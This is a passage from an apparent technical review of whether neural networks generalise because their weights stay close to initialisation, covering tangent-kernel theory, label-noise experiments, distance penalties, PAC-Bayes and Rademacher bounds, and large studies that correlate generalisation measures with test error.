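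The residual includes the random output of the untrained network, which training has to cancel. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, removed this output by training two copies of a network from identical starting weights and using the scaled difference between their outputs. The difference is zero at the start, and the tangent kernel is the same as for a single copy. When they trained a network with 10,000 hidden units to tell handwritten 5s from 8s, test error fell as they reduced the scale of the initial output.

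### True and random labels on MNIST and CIFAR

The formula predicts that, if photographs of the same class produce similar gradients, true labels should lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels should spread over all of them. Arora, Du and colleagues tested this prediction and based a generalisation bound on it in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019).

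They studied a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, small random starting weights and inputs scaled to length 1. Only the hidden layer trained, while the output weights stayed fixed at random signs. As the network gets wider, its tangent kernel approaches a fixed matrix H that depends only on the angles between the inputs:

Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π.

The entry is 0.5 for two identical inputs, about 0.17 for inputs 60 degrees apart, and 0 for inputs at right angles. Anyone with the data can therefore calculate H without training a network. Arora and colleagues proved that in a wide enough network the hidden layer never moves farther from its start than √(yᵀH⁻¹y), apart from small error terms. This expression does not include the width m. Each unit moves less as the layer widens, in proportion to 1/√m in their estimate, so the total distance stays about the same. This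 fits Neyshabur and colleagues' measurements, in which the hidden layer's distance did not grow with width.

The generalisation bound follows from the distance. Rademacher complexity is too large to be useful for the class of all functions that a wide network can compute. For networks within a distance B of the starting weights, however, it is only about B/√(2n), as long as no single unit moves much. Doubling this and substituting the distance for B gives

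test loss ≤ √(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n) + a term that shrinks as n grows,

for losses that lie between 0 and 1. The labels enter through the radius of the ball, which lets the bound differ between true and random labels on the same photographs.

If the labels are random values of +1 and −1, the expected squared distance is at least 2n, whatever the inputs are. Such labels put an equal share of their squared length, on average, along each eigenvector of H, so the expected squared distance is the sum of all the 1/λᵢ. Every diagonal entry of H is 0.5, so the n eigenvalues average 0.5, and the sum is smallest, at 2n, when they are all equal. With 10,000 examples, the typical distance is therefore at least 141. The bound on the loss is then at least 2, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

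Arora and colleagues proved that fitting labels that follow a linear rule y = β·x, with ‖β‖ = 1, requires a distance from initialisation of at most 3, regardless of the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the main term of their generalisation bound is then about 0.04. Fitting labels that follow an even power p of β·x requires a distance of at most 3p. Labels that follow these rules are mostly smaller than 1 in size, so it is fairer to compare how the distance grows with the number of examples, n, than to compare the distances themselves. The distance grows at least as fast as √n for random labels but does not grow with n for a simple rule. Nagarajan and Kolter's measured growth rates for true labels fall between these extremes, at m^0.25 to m^0.4 for m training examples, although their networks were deeper.

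Arora and colleagues ran experiments on two classes from MNIST and two from CIFAR, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images for each data set. They trained a network with 10,000 hidden units by gradient descent on all the images at once until the loss converged. On both data sets the true labels aligned well with the eigenvectors that had the largest eigenvalues, while random labels had nearly equal components along all of them. Training was faster on the true labels, as the theory predicts, and extremely slow on the worst possible labels, which the researchers constructed to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. When they randomised a growing share of the labels, the main term of the bound rose, nearly matching the trend in test error.

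The experiments used networks far narrower than the proofs require. The theorem about training speed requires a width that grows at least as fast as the seventh power of the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, that is 10²⁸ units before any constants, but the experiments used 10,000. The theory evidently applies to networks much narrower than the proofs cover, at least for two-class problems and one hidden layer.

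The bound also bears on claim 2, which concerns bad fits to the *true* labels, because it covers every network in the ball, not only the one gradient descent finds. Suppose a network fits 10,000 true labels exactly but gets half of all fresh examples wrong. Its test loss is at least 0.5, so, apart from small error terms, B√(2/n) must be at least 0.5 and B at least 35. No memorising solution that bad can lie closer to the start. This supports claim 2 directly, but only for extremely wide networks whose movement is spread thinly over the hidden units.

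### Nearly shortest paths in nonlinear models

In the linear case, training reaches the exact nearest fit, but only because the gradients never change. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, studied how much of this result still holds when they do. They considered any model trained on squared error whose gradient matrix J meets two conditions in a ball around the starting point. The singular values of J, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K, must stay between a lower limit α and an upper limit β. J must also not vary too much between points in the ball. The ball has radius 4‖r‖/α, where r is again the initial residual.

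Under these conditions, they proved that gradient descent reaches zero training loss at a geometric rate and never moves farther from its start than 4β/α times the distance to the nearest perfect fit. The same limit applies to the total length of its path, so it cannot take a long detour before converging. With a smaller learning rate, the factor falls to nearly β/α. They also proved that every perfect fit lies at least ‖r‖/β from the start. SGD with one example per step also stays within a similar distance of its start, with high probability.

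The guarantee weakens as the ratio β/α grows. In the example with eigenvalues 4 and 0.04, the singular values are 2 and 0.2, so β/α is 10 and the general guarantee allows a path up to 40 times as long as necessary. In real data sets, the smallest eigenvalues are far smaller relative to the largest, so "near the closest fit" can be a loose description. The theorem also applies to all labels, so a network that memorises random labels takes a nearly shortest path too, but it has to move further than it would to fit structured labels.

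These conditions are hard for neural networks to meet. For networks with one hidden layer, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi could verify them only when there were no more training examples than input dimensions. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the limit there would be 784 images. Their proof also required an activation function whose slope never reaches zero, which excludes ReLU.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 500 and on 5,000 MNIST images with squared error, repeating each run 20 times. They used Adam, which their theorems do not cover. They plotted each layer's distance from initialisation, divided by the layer's initial norm, against the misfit, which is the size of the residual as a fraction of its original size. In the theory, each reduction in the misfit requires a roughly proportional amount of distance. The measured curves were straight until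 the misfit fell to about 0.2 with 500 images and 0.4 with 5,000. After that, each further reduction required more distance. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi attribute this to worsening conditions on J as the network overfits.

When the misfit had fallen to 0.2, the output layer had moved 0.25 times its initial norm with 500 images and 0.5 times with 5,000. Ten times as much data doubled the distance, a growth rate of about n^0.3, which is within the range that Nagarajan and Kolter measured. More data adds more constraints, so theory predicts this growth even when the extra examples improve generalisation. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi cautioned that finding a nearby solution only suggests good generalisation.

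### Clustered inputs and wrong labels

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, studied data sets in which some of the labels are wrong. They proved that a network can recover the correct labels while its weights are still close to their initial values, and that the weights must move much farther to fit the wrong labels. Early stopping means ending training before the network fits every training label.

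Their data model has these parts:

- The inputs have length 1 and form k clusters of roughly equal size. Every input lies within a small distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre.
- Each class has a number between −1 and 1 as its label, and the labels of different classes differ by at least δ. All inputs in a cluster belong to the same class, but a class may contain several clusters.
- Someone then changes at most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster to those of other classes.

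The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and its output weights stay fixed. The number μ measures how easily the network can tell the cluster centres apart. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinitely wide network's tangent kernel, calculated on the centres alone, and is zero if two centres coincide.

#### Recovering the correct labels

The main theorem of Li and colleagues requires tight clusters (ε₀ at most a constant times δμ²/k²) and few wrong labels (ρ at most δ/8). The hidden layer must also be wide, but the required width depends on the number of clusters, not the number of examples. Gradient descent then reaches a network that predicts the correct class for every input within ε₀ of a centre, including training examples with wrong labels and fresh inputs from the clusters. This takes at most on the order of k steps when the centres are well separated.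 Up to that point, the weights move at most a distance of order √(k/μ), a limit that depends on neither the number of examples nor the share of wrong labels.

The tolerance for wrong labels depends on the number of classes. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, δ is 2 and up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. With ten classes spaced evenly between −1 and 1, δ is 2/9 and the limit falls below 3%. Part of this drop comes from putting all the classes on one line, which practical classifiers avoid by giving each class its own output.

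#### The cost of fitting wrong labels

If two inputs at most ε₀ apart have labels at least δ apart, the output of a network that fits both must change at a rate of at least δ/ε₀ between them. At random initialisation, the network's output changes only moderately with the input, and each unit of movement in the weights can raise this rate only by a limited amount. Li and colleagues proved that the weights must therefore travel a distance of order δ/ε₀. A single wrong label is enough to require this. With labels of −1 and 1, inputs 0.1 apart require a movement of order 20, and inputs 0.01 apart require a movement of order 200.

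The required weight norm increases further with more wrong labels. If s examples in a cluster have one label and s have another, it grows as √s·δ/ε₀, so a hundred times as many conflicts need ten times the norm. This lower bound on the norm implies a lower bound on distance from initialisation only if the starting norm is comparatively small.

Much of the gap between the two distances comes from assuming that the clusters are tight. Since ε₀ is at most of order δμ²/k², the distance δ/ε₀ is at least of order k²/μ². For ten clusters and μ = 0.5, this lower bound is 400, compared with 4.5 for √(k/μ). Both figures leave out constants that could change them considerably. Data whose classes blend gradually into each other would not have this gap.

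The argument also applies to correctly labelled data, because it does not require both inputs to be training examples. A network might fit every correct training label but misclassify a new input from one of the clusters. Some training example lies within 2ε₀ of that input, and the network's outputs on the two differ by at least δ/2, so the weights must again have moved a distance of order δ/ε₀. For tightly clustered data, memorising solutions to the true labels therefore lie far from initialisation, as the hypothesis requires.

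#### Why the correct labels come first

The proof splits the residual into two parts. The first, the clean part, is the gap between the network's outputs and the correct labels. The second, the label corruption, is the gap between the correct labels and the training labels. Inputs in the same cluster have almost the same gradient, so the matrix J has at most k large singular values, which correspond to changing the output on a whole cluster at once. The other singular values are small and correspond to changing the output on some members of a cluster relative to others.

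In a cluster of ten examples whose correct label is 1, mislabelling one example as −1 creates a corruption of −2 on that example and 0 on the other nine. The corruption averages −0.2 over the cluster, so the network can fit −0.2 on every example by shifting all ten outputs together. This part accounts for only a tenth of the corruption's squared length. Gradient descent soon brings the network's output on all ten examples to about 0.8, which is closer to 1 than to −1, so even the mislabelled example gets the correct class. The other nine tenths of the corruption lie along directions with small singular values, where fitting is slow and requires the weights to move far from initialisation.

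If the ten inputs are identical, the small singular values are zero and the network cannot fit the wrong label, however long it trains. Li and colleagues proved that early stopping is unnecessary in this special case. Early stopping becomes necessary once the inputs in a cluster differ slightly, because the network can use the differences to memorise.

To see whether real data have this structure, they calculated J for a ResNet-20, an image network with about 270,000 weights, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 of the singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest, both before and after training. Fitting a unit of residual along any of the other directions requires moving the weights more than ten times as far as along the direction with the largest singular value. Random labels would have about 99.8% of their squared length in those other directions. The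 finding supports the assumption about J, which is weaker than the assumption that the photographs form tight clusters.

#### Runs on MNIST

Li and colleagues then trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on 3,000 MNIST images. The runs differed only in the share of labels replaced with random ones. They plotted training accuracy and loss against the distance from initialisation of all the layers combined. The distance needed to fit the training set increased steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

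With 50,000 training images, the same design fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly after 200 passes through the data, and its test accuracy fell. Stopping early kept test accuracy high, and even with half of the labels corrupted, the network's predictions on the training images matched the correct labels nearly 100% of the time.

The proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, trained on tightly clustered inputs and stopped early. Zhang and colleagues' puzzle concerns networks that go on to interpolate. When all the labels are correct, there is no conflict within a cluster, so training to interpolation should do little harm in this model. But this depends on the clusters being tight, and photographs of different frogs vary too much to form a tight cluster.

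### Whether networks fit correct labels first

Because the theory ties distance to training time, it also predicts that a network will fit structured labels before it memorises wrong ones. Most evidence supports this. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) describes fully connected networks trained with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. After five epochs, the networks predicted the correct class for 96.3% of the mislabelled examples at the lowest noise level and 82.8% at the highest, and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, then declined as memorisation progressed. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) separated the two processes in a simulation with 100 examples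 and a 10% chance of a wrong label. On the mislabelled examples, memorising the noise in each input gradually overtook learning the signal shared across the class.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the opposite order on arithmetic tasks. In both small and large models, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones, and the lead was greater when wrong labels were rarer. The kernel theory can accommodate this result because changing one number in a sum changes the answer, so inputs that look alike to an untrained network often have different correct labels. The correct labels are then not especially aligned with the eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues.

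In a second result from the same work, a three-layer network trained on MNIST also fitted wrong labels first when every step used the whole training set. The proposed explanation is that wrong labels can produce a larger gradient per example under full-batch training. This result is harder to dismiss than the first, because MNIST is close to the kind of data that the theory describes and Li and colleagues' theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent. The order of fitting therefore depends on details of training that the simple account omits, and early stopping is not always a safe remedy for wrong labels.

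### Penalising distance directly

If staying near the start protects a network from memorising, a penalty on distance should do so as well. Hu and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the squared loss:

½ Σ (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (c/2)‖w − w₀‖².

This term pulls the weights towards their starting point, whereas weight decay pulls them towards zero. The constant c sets the penalty's strength. In the lazy regime with an initial output of zero, training with the penalty converges to the same function as kernel ridge regression, which replaces K⁻¹ in the solution with (K + cI)⁻¹. The network then fits only a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) of the labels' component along each eigenvector.

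With eigenvalues 4 and 0.04 and c = 0.4, the penalised network fits 91% of the label component shared by the two near-identical inputs, but only 9% of the component on which they disagree. The distance the network moves per unit of disagreement falls from 5 to 0.45. Early stopping has a similar effect: after three steps at a learning rate of 0.2, the network has fitted 99% of the shared component and 2% of the disagreement. Under both methods, the network moves little to fit labels that conflict with those of similar inputs.

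Hu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of the penalised network on correctly labelled test data, although it trains on noisy labels. Its main term is approximately

(√c / 2) √(yᵀK⁻¹y / n),

where y contains the *correct* labels. The remaining terms shrink if c grows slowly with the number of examples. Apart from the factor containing c, this is the quantity in Arora and colleagues' bound for clean training data. A network can thus learn from noisy labels nearly as well as from clean ones, provided that the correct labels themselves need little movement.

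They tested the penalty on telling 5s from 8s in MNIST, using a network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, and on telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR, where 20% of the labels were wrong, using an 11-layer convolutional network. On both, the penalty gave much better test accuracy than plain training, which overfitted the wrong labels, and about the same accuracy as early stopping. With the penalty, test accuracy on CIFAR did not fall towards the end of training, so there was no need to choose a stopping point. The penalty reduced the distance travelled, as intended. Across their experiments, distance grew with the number of examples and the share of wrong labels, but it did not depend on the width or the learning rate once the network was wide enough and the learning rate small enough.

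The penalty directly limits distance from initialisation, and it improved generalisation. But it also stops the network from fitting all of its training labels, and any method that avoids fitting wrong labels ought to help when a fifth of them are wrong. The improvement could therefore have come from staying near the start or simply from fitting the labels imperfectly. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare networks that all fit the same correct labels exactly but end up at different distances from initialisation. Comparing the penalty with ordinary weight decay on the same two problems would also show whether penalising distance from the starting point works better than penalising distance from the origin.

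Hu and colleagues also tested a different method on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, using ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network. This method gives every training example its own adjustable number to absorb errors in its label, and discards these numbers at test time. In the lazy regime it is mathematically equivalent to the distance penalty. With 60% of the labels wrong and a squared-error loss, it reached 83.9% test accuracy at the end of training, compared with 78.7% for early stopping. However, ResNet-34's weights probably moved too far for the equivalence to hold, so this gain is not evidence that a distance penalty would work equally well in such a network.

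## Generalisation bounds and large comparisons, 2017 to 2025

The kernel theory gives a guarantee only for very wide networks whose features barely change. Researchers have also tried to prove generalisation bounds for ordinary networks that stay close to their initialisation, and have tested across thousands of training runs whether networks that stay closer generalise better. The results mostly count against the distance explanation. The bounds are usually too weak to be informative, and in the largest comparison the networks that ended farther from initialisation tended to generalise better.

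### The price of moving, in a PAC-Bayes bound

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on test error that can be calculated from the training run. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a randomly drawn network, not to a single fixed one. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a probability distribution P over the weights, called the prior. After training, the researcher chooses another distribution Q, called the posterior, usually by adding random noise to the trained weights. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, give a simple version. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every choice of Q satisfies

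average test error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

Both averages are over networks drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average, under Q, of log(Q/P). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when Q is concentrated on weights that are very unlikely under P.

In their 2017 bound, Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the random starting weights w₀. The theorem allows this because the starting weights do not depend on the data. Suppose P and Q are bell curves centred on w₀ and on the trained weights w, with the same variance σ² for every weight. Their normalising constants cancel, so at any point v

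log(Q(v)/P(v)) = (‖v − w₀‖² − ‖v − w‖²) / (2σ²).

A draw from Q has the form v = w + u, where u is noise with mean zero. On average, ‖v − w₀‖² equals ‖w − w₀‖² plus the mean of ‖u‖², because the cross term averages to zero. The other squared distance, ‖v − w‖², is just ‖u‖². The noise terms cancel, which leaves

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

With 50,000 training examples and σ = 0.1, a distance of 10 gives a divergence of 5,000, and the square-root term is about √(KL/2n) = 0.22. If the noisy network makes no training errors, it gets at most about 22% of fresh examples wrong. A distance of 100 gives a divergence of 500,000 and a term of 2.2, which is useless as a bound because no error rate exceeds 1. The bound is useful only for distances below about 45.

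Centring the prior on the origin would make the divergence much larger. If the starting weights have norm 100 and training moves them a distance of 10 at right angles to the starting vector, ‖w‖² is 10,100 and the divergence is 505,000, about a hundred times as large as with the prior centred on the starting weights.

More noise reduces how much each unit of distance adds to the bound, but the noisy network must still classify the training examples correctly. The bound is therefore small only if the weights end near their start *and* in a flat region, where noise causes few extra errors. The example's σ = 0.1 is generously large. Common initialisation rules give the incoming weights of a unit with 512 inputs a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.06, so the noise would be larger than most of the weights. With σ = 0.01, a distance of 10 gives a term of 2.2.

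Because the theorem covers every Q at once, it also limits where memorising solutions can lie. If a solution fits all 50,000 training examples even under noise of 0.1 but gets half of all fresh examples wrong, its distance from the start must be at least about 22. But a memorising solution that stops fitting the training data under noise can lie arbitrarily close to the start without violating the theorem, so the theorem supports claim 2 only for flat solutions.

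Dziugaite and Roy obtained a bound below 1 for a real network by training it in the ordinary way, then using SGD to adjust the posterior to minimise the bound. Their guarantee covers the resulting noisy network, not the one that ordinary training produces.

### Bounds for every network in a ball

Another approach is to bound the Rademacher complexity of all networks within a distance r of the start. Nagarajan and Kolter did this for networks with d layers of linear units, which pass on weighted sums without any ReLU or similar function. With m training inputs, the complexity is at most of order

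d cᵈ (r + 1)ᵈ · max‖xᵢ‖ / √m,

where c is a constant, apart from logarithmic factors. The width does not appear. The reason is that a random starting matrix is long but does not stretch inputs much. Its norm grows as the square root of the width, while its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input, stays roughly constant. Moving the matrix a distance r adds at most r to that value. The stretching factors of the d layers multiply, which produces the power d.

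A stack of linear layers can compute only linear functions, so this theorem was a feasibility check. Nagarajan and Kolter reasoned that if width had mattered even for linear networks, there would have been no hope of removing it for nonlinear ones. They left the nonlinear case open. Replacing the norm with the distance from initialisation tightens existing bounds for ReLU networks by a factor of the square root of the width, but they still depend on width.

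The power d also makes the bound much larger. With five layers and r = 10, (r + 1)⁵ is 161,051. Dividing by √50,000 leaves about 720, even if every other factor is 1.

Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoided this exponential growth with depth. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it has far fewer free weights than a fully connected layer of the same size. Long and Sedghi measured how far each layer had moved by the largest singular value of its change, and added these values over the layers to get a total β. In their basic setting, every layer starts with a largest singular value of 1. If β is at least 5, then with probability at least 1 − δ every network within β of the start satisfies

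test loss ≤ training loss + C √( (W(β + log λ) + log(1/δ)) / n ).

Here W is the number of trainable weights, λ limits how steeply the loss can change with the network's output, and C is an unspecified constant. The number of pixels does not appear.

If layer i moves by βᵢ, it stretches its input by a factor of at most 1 + βᵢ. The product of these factors is at most e^β, which is still exponential in β. But the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of networks needed to approximate every network in the ball, and taking the logarithm turns e^β into β.

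Long and Sedghi compared their generalisation bound with a 2017 bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. In the example they used, each of L layers starts by copying its input, and training adds the same small amount to every filter entry. Their bound grows in proportion to L, while the older one contains the factor (c + 1)ᴸ, where c is the number of channels per layer. For 64 channels and ten layers, that factor is about 10¹⁸.

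However, the new bound contains the number of weights, which distance was supposed to replace. A network the size of the small Inception has 33 weights per CIFAR-10 training example. At β = 5 the square root is about 13, so the bound is uninformative unless C is very small.

Long and Sedghi's β also differs from the ordinary distance. For example, if the change to one layer has a hundred singular values, all equal to 1, its length is 10 but it adds only 1 to β.

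### Bounds that get worse with more data

A generalisation bound that is far too large can still be informative if it rises and falls with the real error. Nagarajan and Kolter found that distance-based bounds can fail to do even this. The distance the weights move from initialisation grows with the number of training examples m, typically at a rate between m^0.25 and m^0.4, which works against the 1/√m factor that makes the bounds shrink.

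Suppose that the distance r grows as m^0.3. The effect depends on the power of r in the bound.

| Main term of the bound | Growth with m | Effect of ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| r/√m | m^−0.2 | Falls to 63% |
| r²/√m | m^0.1 | Rises by 26% |
| r⁵/√m | m | Rises tenfold |

If σ stays fixed, the PAC-Bayes term above has the form r/√m, so it would still shrink as the amount of data m grows. A bound of the form r⁵/√m, as for five linear layers, rises in proportion to m while the real error falls. It would shrink only if the distance r grew more slowly than m^0.1.

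Nagarajan and Kolter then calculated two published bounds for their five-layer MNIST networks, trained with a batch size of 1. Both bounds contain distances from initialisation, scaled layer by layer, and the product of the layers' largest singular values. That product grew in proportion to m, the number of training examples. The bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, so ten times as much data made them nearly five times as large, while test error fell. Replacing the weight count used in older bounds with norms removed one source of looseness but introduced another, since the older bounds are enormous but fall as 1/√m.

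They looked for ways to fix the bounds. Requiring a larger margin on the training examples did not remove the growth. Measuring distance from the best possible centre instead of the initialisation did not remove it either, because solutions trained from the same start on two separate data sets also moved apart as m grew. Larger batches helped. The objection is therefore strongest for small-batch training and for bounds that multiply over layers.

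Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind all these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training and test error for every network in some set. They constructed three settings in which gradient descent generalises well but any two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly useless: a linear classifier, a wide ReLU network, and an infinitely wide network with exponential units and frozen hidden weights. Even if the set contains only networks that gradient descent produces, all with test error below some small ε, the bound cannot be lower than about 1 − ε.

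This follows if, for a typical training set S, the collection includes a network trained on other data that misclassifies almost all of S. That network's error is near 0 on fresh examples and near 1 on S, so the gap is nearly 1. Nagarajan and Kolter describe such networks as having simple decision boundaries with "microscopic complexities". They show that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous here, but they do not rule out useful bounds when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

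These results weaken the attempts to prove the distance hypothesis more than they weaken the hypothesis itself. Claim 2 says that *most* of the reachable fits near the start generalise, whereas uniform convergence requires all of them to generalise, on every typical training set. A few networks that generalise badly can therefore invalidate the guarantee even if most fits generalise well. Without such a guarantee, the claim about proportions has to rest on experiments or another kind of proof.

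### Ranking 2,187 networks

A loose bound may still contain a quantity that ranks networks correctly by test error. Multiplying that quantity by a thousand would make it worthless as a guarantee but leave the ranking unchanged. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested more than 40 measures by how well they ranked trained networks.

They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay, and dropout, which switches off a random share of the units during training. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each combination, 3⁷ = 2,187 in all. Five repetitions and a further set of runs on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, brought the total above 10,000. Training stopped when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, and they discarded the few networks that never reached that value. They used no data augmentation, because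 it prevented many networks from fitting the training set.

All the networks used batch normalisation, so Jiang and colleagues folded the normalisation into the preceding layer's weights before measuring anything. Otherwise, rescaling those weights could have changed the measurements without changing the network's output. The same problem complicates Keskar and colleagues' earlier measurements.

The score was Kendall's rank correlation τ. Take every pair of networks and ask whether the one with the larger value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. Then

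τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

The rank correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an uninformative one and −1 for a perfectly reversed one. Since training error was close to zero, the generalisation gap nearly equalled test error.

An overall τ can mislead when one setting dominates. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure ranking networks by depth, and at random when depths are equal, would score τ = 0.362 in their experiments. They therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, averaged it over the groups, and then averaged the results over the seven settings to get Ψ. The depth-only measure scores only 0.11 on Ψ. They call Ψ only a "small step" towards finding out what causes good generalisation.

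The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. "Distance" is the squared distance from initialisation, which ranks networks in the same order as the distance itself. "Spectral distance" is the sum of the squares of the largest singular value of each layer's change. "Sharpness" is high when a small perturbation, scaled to the size of each weight, disrupts the fit to the training set. A positive number means that larger values of the measure went with worse generalisation, as the distance hypothesis suggests.

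| Setting varied | Distance | Spectral distance | Weight norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.317 | −0.458 | 0.236 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | −0.833 | −0.838 | −0.516 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | −0.718 | −0.568 | 0.174 | 0.762 |
| Depth | 0.526 | 0.738 | 0.330 | 0.824 |
| Optimiser | −0.214 | −0.319 | 0.187 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | −0.669 | −0.182 | 0.124 | 0.741 |
| Width | −0.166 | −0.171 | −0.170 | 0.269 |
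| Overall τ | −0.263 | −0.110 | 0.073 | 0.484 |
| Ψ | −0.341 | −0.257 | 0.052 | 0.516 |

An overall τ of −0.263 means that the network nearer its start had the smaller gap in only about 37% of pairs. For six of the seven settings, both kinds of distance tended to be larger when the gap was smaller. The exception was depth, where deeper networks had smaller gaps and tended to end nearer their start. The five repetitions gave almost the same scores. When training stopped earlier, at a cross-entropy of 0.1, most of the distance scores were closer to zero (Ψ was −0.269), but none changed sign.

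On SVHN, distance had an overall τ of +0.177, but its Ψ was still negative, at −0.220. The positive τ is probably due to depth, because the score for depth was 0.887 and two thirds of all pairs differ in depth.

Weight decay can by itself move the weights away from their initialisation, so it could have produced the negative correlation. Jiang and colleagues still found a negative correlation when they repeated the analysis on the networks trained without weight decay.

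When only width varied, the number of weights scored −0.171, almost the same as distance. The simplest reading is that distance rose with width in nearly every comparison. But Neyshabur and colleagues and Nagarajan and Kolter found that distance stayed flat or fell as fully connected networks got wider. Weight decay may explain part of this difference, because wider layers start with larger norms for it to shrink.

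Distance also predicted generalisation poorly when included in a PAC-Bayes bound. The measure based on ‖w − w₀‖²/σ² scored a Ψ of only 0.066. Replacing the distance with the weight norm raised this to 0.360, and the noise tolerance σ alone scored 0.346. Most of the predictive power came from flatness, as measured by σ, and adding the distance removed most of that power.

### Loose bounds, poor correlations and false causes

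These failures bear on different parts of the hypothesis. A loose bound doesn't prove that nearby solutions generalise, but they may still do so. The negative correlations are evidence against the narrower claim that, among ordinary training runs, networks that end closer to their initialisation generalise better. Keskar and colleagues' small-batch runs had already counted against that claim. Jiang and colleagues trained all their networks normally on true labels, so their comparison cannot show whether deliberately memorising networks lie farther from initialisation.

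Jiang and colleagues deliberately left out random labels because they regard varying the share of them as a misleading test that changes the data set artificially. Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that distance rises with label noise comes from this kind of test. Label noise is relevant to a hypothesis about memorisation, but a measure can pass that test and still fail to rank networks that people would use in practice.

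A correlation of either sign between distance and generalisation does not show whether a short distance causes good generalisation. The number of steps a network needed to reach a cross-entropy of 0.1 had an overall τ of −0.264, practically the same as distance. This τ was also strongly negative for dropout (−0.861), batch size (−0.664) and weight decay (−0.628). Settings that make the training data harder to fit may lengthen training, move the weights farther from initialisation and improve generalisation through some other mechanism. The correlation would then be negative whether distance itself was harmful, helpful or irrelevant.

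To get closer to causes, Jiang and colleagues estimated how much information each measure adds about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap when some of their settings are already known. They calculated this for every choice of up to two known settings and kept the lowest value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test ignores direction, so a measure can score well even if it consistently ranks the networks in the wrong order. Distance scored 0.0128, the weight norm 0.0038 and sharpness 0.0544, compared with 0.0001 for random numbers. Distance evidently adds a little information beyond the settings.

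Even a direct intervention, such as adding the measure to the loss as a penalty, may not show whether the measure affects generalisation. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons. The penalty can make the loss harder to minimise, so a bad result may reflect poor optimisation. And if SGD already keeps the measure small, an explicit penalty may add nothing even when the measure matters. Hu and colleagues' results with a distance penalty are ambiguous for another reason, because the penalty also stopped the network from fitting wrong labels.

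### Robustness across settings

A measure can do well on average and still fail completely in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore judged measures by their worst performance across many experimental settings. A measure passed only if it predicted the direction of the change in generalisation in every setting. None of the candidates passed, including distance from initialisation and the measures that did well on average, so the result does not single out a better explanation than distance.

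Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, asked whether a measure stays about the same when a change to training leaves test error almost unaffected. They call a measure fragile if it changes anyway. They trained three image networks (Network-in-Network, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The runs covered seven learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds.

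For each combination of network and data set, they took pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculated |log C − log C′|, where C and C′ are the two runs' values of the measure. They took the median over pairs, then the median of those medians over the six combinations. Exponentiating the result gives the typical ratio between the values of the measure for two runs with similar test errors.

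| Measure | Median log difference | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1.0 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.2 |
| Weight norm | 0.895 | 2.4 |
| Spectral distance from initialisation | 1.371 | 3.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 1.405 | 4.1 |

Two networks with the same test error thus typically differed by a factor of four in their distance from initialisation. On Fashion-MNIST the factor was about 5.5 or more for all three networks. Most of this variation came from the training settings, not the random seed. In the PAC-Bayes example with σ = 0.1, a fourfold increase in distance raises the term from 0.22 to 0.89. However, stability alone does not make a measure useful, and Zhang and Louis acknowledge that the number of weights is perfectly stable here but explains very little.

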